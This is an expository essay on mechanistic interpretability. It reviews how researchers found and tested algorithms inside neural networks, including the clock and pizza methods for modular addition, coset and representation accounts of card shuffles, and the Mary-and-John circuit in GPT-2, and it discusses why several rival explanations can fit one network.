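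In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised its training pairs but got the others wrong. It began to get those right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

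The hypothesis came from exploration. Tom Lieberum, a team member, noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda then used the weights to work out an algorithm that would produce such waves. The algorithm places each number on a circle and adds the angles.

On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

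cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 + 3, the first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle of 1 on the clock. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, the next hour, 2, gets 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

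If the 113 numbers were placed in order around a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is a small difference. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. On the circle with steps of 42, a neighbour of the right answer scores only −0.69. A candidate 35 away from the right answer still scores 0.998 on that circle, but it scores −0.52 on the circle with steps of 14. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five circles, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores.

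Nanda and colleagues tested this with their own versions of a probe and a lesion. They took the probe's ten directions, two for each circle, from the weights that connect the neurons to the output, rather than finding them by training. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in activations. The output layer uses these directions, whereas a trained probe might have found the sum somewhere the network never uses it.

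They measured how each lesion changed the network's loss, the average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Someone who lesioned single neurons without the hypothesis would have had no reason to group them this way.

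The algorithm also made grokking easier to understand. Nanda and colleagues measured, throughout training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did on its training pairs without them. The network had begun to rely on the circles after about 1,400 passes, and the mechanism was largely in place by 9,400. A graph of accuracy doesn't show this progress. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

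### Clocks and pizzas

Circles are weaker evidence for this algorithm than they had seemed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with every attention weight fixed at the same value. Both arranged the numbers on circles. But Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, has to multiply cosines and sines, and of the two kinds of attention, only ordinary attention can do this.

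The network with fixed attention averages the two points instead. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the answer, 1. The midpoint between 12 and 1 lies in the same direction. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which gives the method its name. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 10 and 4 have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, as do 11 and 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another.

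If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The last factor is 1 for the right answer in both algorithms. The Clock should therefore give the right answer the same score for every sum, while the Pizza's score should depend on how far apart a and b are. On the 12-hour clock, the Pizza would give the right answer a score of 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The network with fixed attention showed this dependence, and the one with ordinary attention didn't.

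Zhong and colleagues then restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula for 75%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might well have accepted 75% as support for it.

The Clock hypothesis led Zhong and colleagues to the Pizza, which they found by asking where the Clock's predictions failed. The Pizza doesn't refute the account of Nanda and colleagues, whose network had ordinary attention, but it shows how little we can infer from that account about other networks. Zhong and colleagues could move a network from one algorithm to the other by changing how much of its learned attention they kept. They also found many networks that fit neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, put the numbers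 on circles.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both sets. They show that neurons in all these networks respond to such sets, or to approximate versions of them when the modulus is prime. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

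This more abstract description covers more networks, but it leaves out the dependence on a − b that separated the Clock from the Pizza. Someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know which version it uses.

Knowing the algorithm for one task can also mislead researchers about the next. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent messiness to analyzing the activations with waves suited to addition. When numbers are written as powers of the same base, multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's activations consist of a few clean waves, and the network turns out to run the clock algorithm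 on the exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric identities in a model that generates pictures of the answers.

Some researchers now build the algorithm into the network before training. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts a network's geometry to favour circles, because this should let it skip the memorising phase. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, choose starting weights that carry out a known algorithm for classifying textures and limit how far training can move them. They expect the trained network to keep roughly the same interpretation. This is plausible, but even small changes to the weights may alter what the network computes, so each step would need its own test.

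### Two algorithms for shuffling

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every combination can be undone. The 120 shuffles of five cards form another group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. Here the hypothesis came first, from pure mathematics. They credit a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw a connection with representation theory. This theory assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

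ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is highest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on the five-card shuffles. Traces from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its outputs. Of 120 possible dimensions, the input weights used only the 17 that these two representations need. Removing the larger representation's ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, whereas removing parts that the algorithm doesn't use made no difference. They were puzzled that, over 50 training runs, the networks learned one four-dimensional representation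 much more often than another of the same size.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same design and came to a different conclusion. They formed their hypothesis by looking at plots of each neuron's total input, before the network turns negative values into zero. This input took only a few distinct values, which depended on cosets. For example, the 24 shuffles that leave card 1 in place form a smaller group within the 120, and its cosets are five sets of 24 shuffles, grouped by where card 1 ends up.

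Suppose a neuron has to detect whether card 1 ends up in place 5 after two shuffles. The five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the value of the place to which the first shuffle moves card 1, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 5. The total is zero exactly when these are the same place, which means that card 1 ends up in place 5. Checking all 25 combinations of card and place identifies the combined effect of the two shuffles.

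The coset and matrix multiplication accounts could each explain much of the other's evidence. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks, but this lesion can't show what the remaining neurons compute. They also proved that a network that only counts shared cosets would produce outputs that correlate with the matrix traces, even though it multiplies no matrices. They looked for matrix multiplication and found only the trivial case of multiplying 1 and −1.

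They then ran an experiment to compare the two accounts. In the coset account, a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from everything else, and the network loses information when it turns negative totals into zero. Replacing each total with its absolute value should therefore reduce the loss. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix algorithm gave no reason to expect.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, complain that interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". That fairly describes the first study of shuffles, where four kinds of evidence all agreed with an algorithm the researchers already had in mind. It describes the second study, by Stander and colleagues, less well, though they could recognise a coset only because mathematicians had already studied this group thoroughly.

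### What both accounts left out

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. In the networks they studied, the matrices rearrange a fixed set of points. For the representation that the networks learn most often, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each matrix moves them exactly as the corresponding shuffle moves the cards. Input weights that fit both earlier descriptions must have this form.

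A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, which explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations more often than the other. The more common one needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It first builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. A good explanation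 should guarantee a high accuracy in less time than testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for each of them. The matrix explanation also gave no useful guarantee, because it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply the matrices. Their own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

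They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got qualitatively similar results. The original experiments were therefore good evidence against the matrix multiplication explanation, but only weak evidence for the coset explanation.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the calculation assumes the worst at every step. *Compact Proofs* warns that small errors can accumulate until the guarantee is worthless. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic about the coset account. But the low guarantees for their own account were informative, because they then found that many of those networks departed from it in a specific way, such as missing pairs of points. Neither earlier description had revealed these departures, because the networks matched both.

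*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) applies a harder test to the same kind of network. Before training, the paper uses the group's multiplication table to compute what the network will learn, so the explanation cannot be fitted to the finished weights.

### The Mary-and-John circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to". The model gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it requires the correct name to be more probable than every other word too.) There was no textbook algorithm to test, because GPT-2 small was not built to solve a mathematical problem. The paper proposed an algorithm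 with three steps: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining one.

The hypothesis came partly before the exploration and partly out of it. Wang and colleagues picked the task because a simple algorithm would solve it. To find the parts, however, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only where it fed directly into the final scores, and noted which heads mattered. Then they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

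| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Send much the same signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
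| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Do the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

The algorithm explains most of this list. For instance, researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns, but without the algorithm it would be hard to see why a task about names needs them. The algorithm also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. The model predicted "John" over "Mary" in 23.4% of such sentences, compared with 0.4% when the extra name was another "John". Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

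The algorithm's three steps don't require heads that lower the score of the right answer, but the model has them. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads, the negative name movers, keep the model from being too confident. The algorithm also doesn't specify how the model marks a repeated name. The model passed on both the name and the position of the first "John", and the position had more influence.

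### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues checked the circuit's faithfulness by setting every component outside the circuit to its average value. They measured the score of "Mary" minus that of "John". This difference was 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit that left out the negative and backup heads came within 0.1, so a researcher using only this test would have preferred a circuit known to be incomplete.

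Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave them performing alike. The full circuit passed when they removed random heads or whole groups, and the smaller circuit did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging choice of heads, they found sets whose removal made the full circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost all of the original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning.

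*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three stricter statistical tests to six published circuits. First, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on a random example as to underperform it. Second, when the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the original model's scores. Third, removing any connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a connection that was added to it at random. Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests. The Mary-and-John circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year failed all three, and a circuit for repeating text passed two.

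Shi and colleagues designed these tests for an ideal circuit, and they found that the published circuits were far better than random parts of the model. The failures are also evidence against the list of connections, not against the algorithm's three steps. GPT-2 small might follow the algorithm using more parts than anyone has listed, or it might do something else as well, and these tests can't distinguish the two possibilities.

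The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor blind test for automated research, because an AI agent that reports finding it may only be recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, simply asked about the name movers and S-inhibition heads, describes them but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

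### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

The disputes over the clock and coset algorithms were partly about whether different networks use the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to answer that question without first identifying either network's algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should not change its algorithm. Then they measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If networks A and B share an algorithm, a variant of A should be as likely to resemble B as to resemble A. The score, called congruity, is 1 when this holds and 0 when every variant is closer to its own original.

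Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sorted the list, but was only 0.01 between those four and the two that counted, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

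For the Mary-and-John task, earlier researchers had traced one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. When the two families were compared, congruity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the findings to the one with 2.8 billion.

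Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than the circuits would suggest, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why. Activations could also be similar because the models learned from similar text, regardless of how they process the names. Making variants requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so for this task the method still depends on someone having already traced the circuit.

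## Proofs that rival explanations can fit one network

The coset and matrix accounts of card shuffling each fitted much of the other's evidence until Stander and colleagues found an experiment that distinguished them. Some pairs of explanations can't be distinguished by any of the usual experiments. Identifiability means that the available evidence fits only one of the candidate explanations. It depends on the network, the experiments and the list of candidates, so collecting more data of the same kind won't always achieve it.

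### Two pathways that each suffice

Méloux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

A researcher who wants to find the circuit responsible for the output has four candidates: neither neuron, A alone, B alone, or both. To test a candidate, she sets every neuron outside it to zero and checks whether the output is still correct. A alone passes because it still copies X. B alone and the two together also pass. She can't narrow the candidates further by testing more inputs, because there are only two and she has tried both.

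If she prefers the smallest circuit, she can discard the pair, but A and B remain tied. Swapping the two neurons would not change the network, so no general preference for one kind of circuit over another can break the tie.

A different experiment can. Suppose she fixes A at 1 and asks what each candidate predicts. The network now outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit that contains only B has no place for A, so it predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. If X is 0 half the time, the candidates have these error rates:

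| Circuit | No intervention | A fixed at 1 | B fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A alone | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B alone | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the circuit with both neurons makes no errors, and the rule of preferring the smallest circuit had already discarded it.

In general, Méloux and colleagues describe an interpretability task as a set of questions about a network, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error D. An explanation e has the average error

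L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions and D counts wrong outputs. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, so dropping questions can only enlarge it.

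With two neurons, the questions to add were obvious. In a language model, a spare pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

The two neurons are an example of overdetermination, in which each of several pathways in a network is enough to produce the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, in which many models fit the same observations equally well. A large probe for parts of speech, for example, may have found a general pattern or just memorised the words. This ambiguity can arise even if the network has no spare pathways.

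Underspecification mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer explanations, for instance by using smaller probes. Overdetermination mainly affects lesions, circuits and interchange interventions, and researchers can reduce it by intervening in more ways. Allowing fewer explanations can do harm when the problem is overdetermination, as the preference for the smallest circuit did.

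### An exhaustive search

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network, so it is hard to tell how common such ties are. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper that Méloux also led, used networks small enough to list every explanation. The main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true. The experimenters wanted to know which simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network used to compute XOR, and where in the network they were.

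To answer such a question, researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or they can start from a proposed algorithm and then look for it in the network, as in distributed alignment search. The experimenters tried both approaches.

They first looked for where the network computes XOR by running every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections removed. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of these circuits layer by layer, counting a neuron as a gate if some cut-off divided its activations into a high group and a low group that matched the gate's outputs. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

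In another of the paper's XOR networks, one circuit had 24 valid interpretations. One of its neurons shows how a circuit can have so many. The neuron is most active when both inputs are false, less active when one is true, and least active when both are true. If it counts as "on" above 0.321, it is on only when neither input is true, so it is a NOR gate. If it counts as on above −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are true, so it is a NAND gate. Either reading works if the interpretation of the other neurons changes to match.

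Some of these excess interpretations come from requiring every variable to be true or false. If an explanation could say that the neuron tracks how many inputs are true, researchers wouldn't have to choose between NOR and NAND. The interpretations also only had to fit activations from the network's normal operation, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the results of interventions.

The search that began with the algorithm did use interventions. For the main example, the experimenters tried only two algorithms and searched all groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate gates. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. For the other network, they listed all 56 XOR formulas that use only AND, OR and NOT, up to a fixed depth. Four had a perfect match.

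A perfect score is easier to get here than in most studies because XOR has only four possible inputs. That gives 16 combinations of a base and a source for each variable, each with only two outcomes. A language task would allow far more tests. But the search let variables occupy only whole neurons. It would have found at least as many matches if it had also allowed rotated directions, as distributed alignment search does.

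As the experimenters widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they looked for a circuit first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with an algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the experimenters skipped circuits that used most of the network.

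Training a network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. Language models are much larger than these networks and do many more tasks, so the two trends together don't show how ambiguous their circuits will be.

The paper includes one slightly more realistic case, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one in these experiments, and the paper questions whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

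### A theorem about alignment maps

The exhaustive search kept its alignment maps simple, and the tests still failed to separate the candidates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that a network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task, with perfect agreement on every interchange intervention. The proof makes five assumptions:

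| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| One could number all the possible inputs in a list. | True of text and digital images. |
| In every layer, different inputs produce different activations. | Almost certain for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding. |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer. | Not guaranteed, but apparently true of language models in practice. |
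| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer. | Likely for a large network and a reasonable algorithm. |
| The network solves the task. | True of most networks that anyone wants to explain. |

The network that adds three numbers can show how the proof works. Its unit h1 carries a + b, h2 carries c, and the output is their sum. An absurd algorithm for the same task multiplies a by b, divides the product by b, and then adds b and c. It gives the right answer whenever b isn't zero, but the network does no multiplication.

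With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 7, 6) as the source, swapping in the source's product changes the algorithm's product from 2 to 28, so the algorithm outputs 28 ÷ 2 + 2 + 3 = 19. In the network, swapping h1 gives 14, swapping h2 gives 9 and swapping both gives 17. Swapping h3 changes nothing. None of these swaps gives 19, so with the units as they stand, the test correctly rejects the algorithm.

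An unrestricted map can make the explanation fit. It first gives the activations new coordinates, each of which identifies the input by itself. Such coordinates exist because the inputs can be listed but the real numbers can't, so there are more than enough numbers to label every input. The researcher then declares that one coordinate stands for the product a × b. This is consistent because the input determines the product. For example, if the coordinate identifies the input as (4, 7, 6), then a × b is 28.

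After a swap, that coordinate contains the serial number of (4, 7, 6) and the others contain the serial number of (1, 2, 3). No single input produces this mixture, so the person constructing the map can assign it activations that make the network output 19, such as h1 = 12.5 and h2 = 6.5. Infinitely many sets of activations give 19, so every mixture can have its own set and the map remains invertible. In a deeper network, the proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to preserve information about earlier variables.

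The map does all the multiplication and division, and it contains the right answer to every possible swap. The network only adds h1 and h2 at the end. A rotation can't do this, because it applies the same fixed rule to mixtures as to ordinary activations. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting. They prove that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples.

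### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested what can be learned in practice by training several kinds of map, including non-linear ones built from reversible neural networks. Their first task was hierarchical equality, where one algorithm compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. With a linear map, this algorithm fitted much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which suggests that the two intermediate results are in the early layers. With a ten-layer non-linear map, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where those results were. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

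The maps failed for one algorithm, which had a variable that copied the first item, and all of them scored about 50%. The activations did seem to contain the item, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary-and-John task. The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name, then answers with the other name. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, even though they had not been trained.

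The theorem doesn't cover random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. But a learned map can change the activations whenever the base and the source differ, so it can steer even a random model towards the predicted name. The map can't improve the model's answers when nothing is swapped, so reporting ordinary accuracy alongside the score would reveal such cases.

The complexity of the map was more informative than the best score. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the largest model began to learn the task at about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

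Sutter and colleagues can't give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, although these results might seem to favour them. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so it may have learned part of the task. Researchers had the same dispute about powerful probes and never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

### An older triviality argument

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar problem when they attacked the idea that a physical system performs a computation whenever someone can match its states to the computation's states. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. Anyone can label those states afterwards as the steps of a program, so by this definition almost everything performs almost every computation.

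David Chalmers and others replied with stricter definitions. The system must have a separate part for each of the computation's variables, and it must be true that it would have behaved correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. Labels assigned to a rock's states over one afternoon don't meet these conditions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem is a stronger argument of the same kind, because causal abstraction already includes both conditions.

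They accept the theorem's conclusion. In their minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm if some map makes the interventions match, so the network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. But they deny that every one of these algorithms explains what the network does.

One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality. One part checks whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part checks whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the first part's result agrees with the final answer, so an alignment map can find the usual algorithm in this circuit. However, to change the algorithm's variable for the first pair, an experimenter would have to rewire the part that computes the answer. Many people would say the circuit doesn't really use that algorithm.

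Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to what people want from an explanation. A researcher who cared only about one network's answers to a fixed set of inputs could hardly ask for more than a map that gives her perfect control. Usually, though, she has seen a small sample of the network's behaviour and wants to predict the rest, including its behaviour after further training. An algorithm helps her do this only if the network also applies it to new cases. This is more likely if the map relies on representations that the network uses, which is one reason to favour linear maps.

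Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered versions changed details such as the currency. Sutter and colleagues found that one of their learned maps scored poorly on the Mary-and-John task when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

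### How far restrictions and predictions help

Researchers can use the test with new names to reject a map without first deciding how networks store information. The test works against maps learned from a limited sample, but not against the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which covers every possible input, including new names. That map would probably fail after the network was retrained, and nobody could construct it for a real model anyway. In practice, then, testing predictions answers much of the theorem's challenge.

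The choice of restriction remains open. Geiger and colleagues expect the right one to vary between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Linear maps would miss variables in some small recurrent networks, where the direction of the activations stores a symbol and their size stores its position in a sequence. Geiger and colleagues know of no similar case in a large pretrained language model. The lack of known cases is weak evidence for linearity, because most of the studies they list looked only for linear structure.

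A linear map can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues, cited by Sutter and colleagues, found that swapping a direction can change a model's output by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended variable. Defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That supports using the direction to steer the model, but not the claim that the model normally uses it.

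Restricting the map also doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the exhaustive search, which allowed no rotations and still found 159 matches. New inputs can't separate those explanations either, because XOR has only four possible inputs. Experimenters would need to intervene on several parts of the network at once, or retrain it on a related task and see which algorithm best predicts what it learns.

An easier check is to test whether a map scores better on the trained network than on a random, untrained one. On the Mary-and-John task, the linear map does, but the eight-layer map scores just as well on the untrained network. This check can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network better than they fit the random one.

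### Matching claims to evidence

Even a well-controlled result can support less than a paper claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers match each claim to one of three kinds of evidence, using a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the activations at one layer, and let y record whether the model refuses:

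| Kind of evidence | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict y? | One can read refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does setting h to a new value change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions. | This is the model's refusal mechanism. |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. What change to h would have made it refuse? | This change would have made it refuse this time. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

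An association means that p(y | h) differs from p(y). An intervention concerns p(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" means that an experimenter set h to h′ instead of waiting for that value to occur. If an earlier layer affects both h and the refusal, h can predict refusal even though changing h has no effect on it.

Joshi and colleagues applied the scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The proportion depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which they had to assign to a level. Some of the papers may use these verbs loosely.

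Counterfactuals seem less of an obstacle in a neural network than the scheme suggests. Unlike a doctor, who can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment, a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are still difficult, such as what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful. Researchers need an explanatory model to propose which activations stand for recognising harm and what should stay the same when they change.

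Even evidence of the right kind can fit many explanations, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a separate problem. For example, the perfect scores on random language models came from interventions. If patching a component changes the output, that component is enough to change it, but it may not be necessary, and other components may also be enough. Different sets of sparse autoencoder features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, more of the same data won't separate them.

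A researcher can tolerate more or less of this ambiguity depending on her purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding a group of directions that jointly carry related concepts may be enough for steering a model. Editing a particular piece of knowledge would require separating the individual directions.

A claim about mechanism needs more than probing or lesion results. Without a hypothesis, a researcher doesn't know which variable to swap or what result to predict. Even if her hypothesis scores perfectly, she still has to ask which rival hypotheses would have scored as well. Méloux and colleagues recommend that she report every explanation consistent with her evidence. For example, if she had tested their two-neuron network only by ablation, she should report that either pathway is sufficient rather than name A or B as the circuit.

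## Exploring and using findings without an explanation

Researchers have to propose an algorithm before they can test it, and several of the best proposals came from exploration. The clock algorithm began with waves that a researcher noticed in a network's activations, and the coset algorithm began with plots of single neurons. Defenders of exploratory work also argue that some mechanisms are so unlike what people expect that nobody would have proposed them in advance. They point out that a finding can be useful even if nobody ever explains it.

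### Hypotheses that came from exploration

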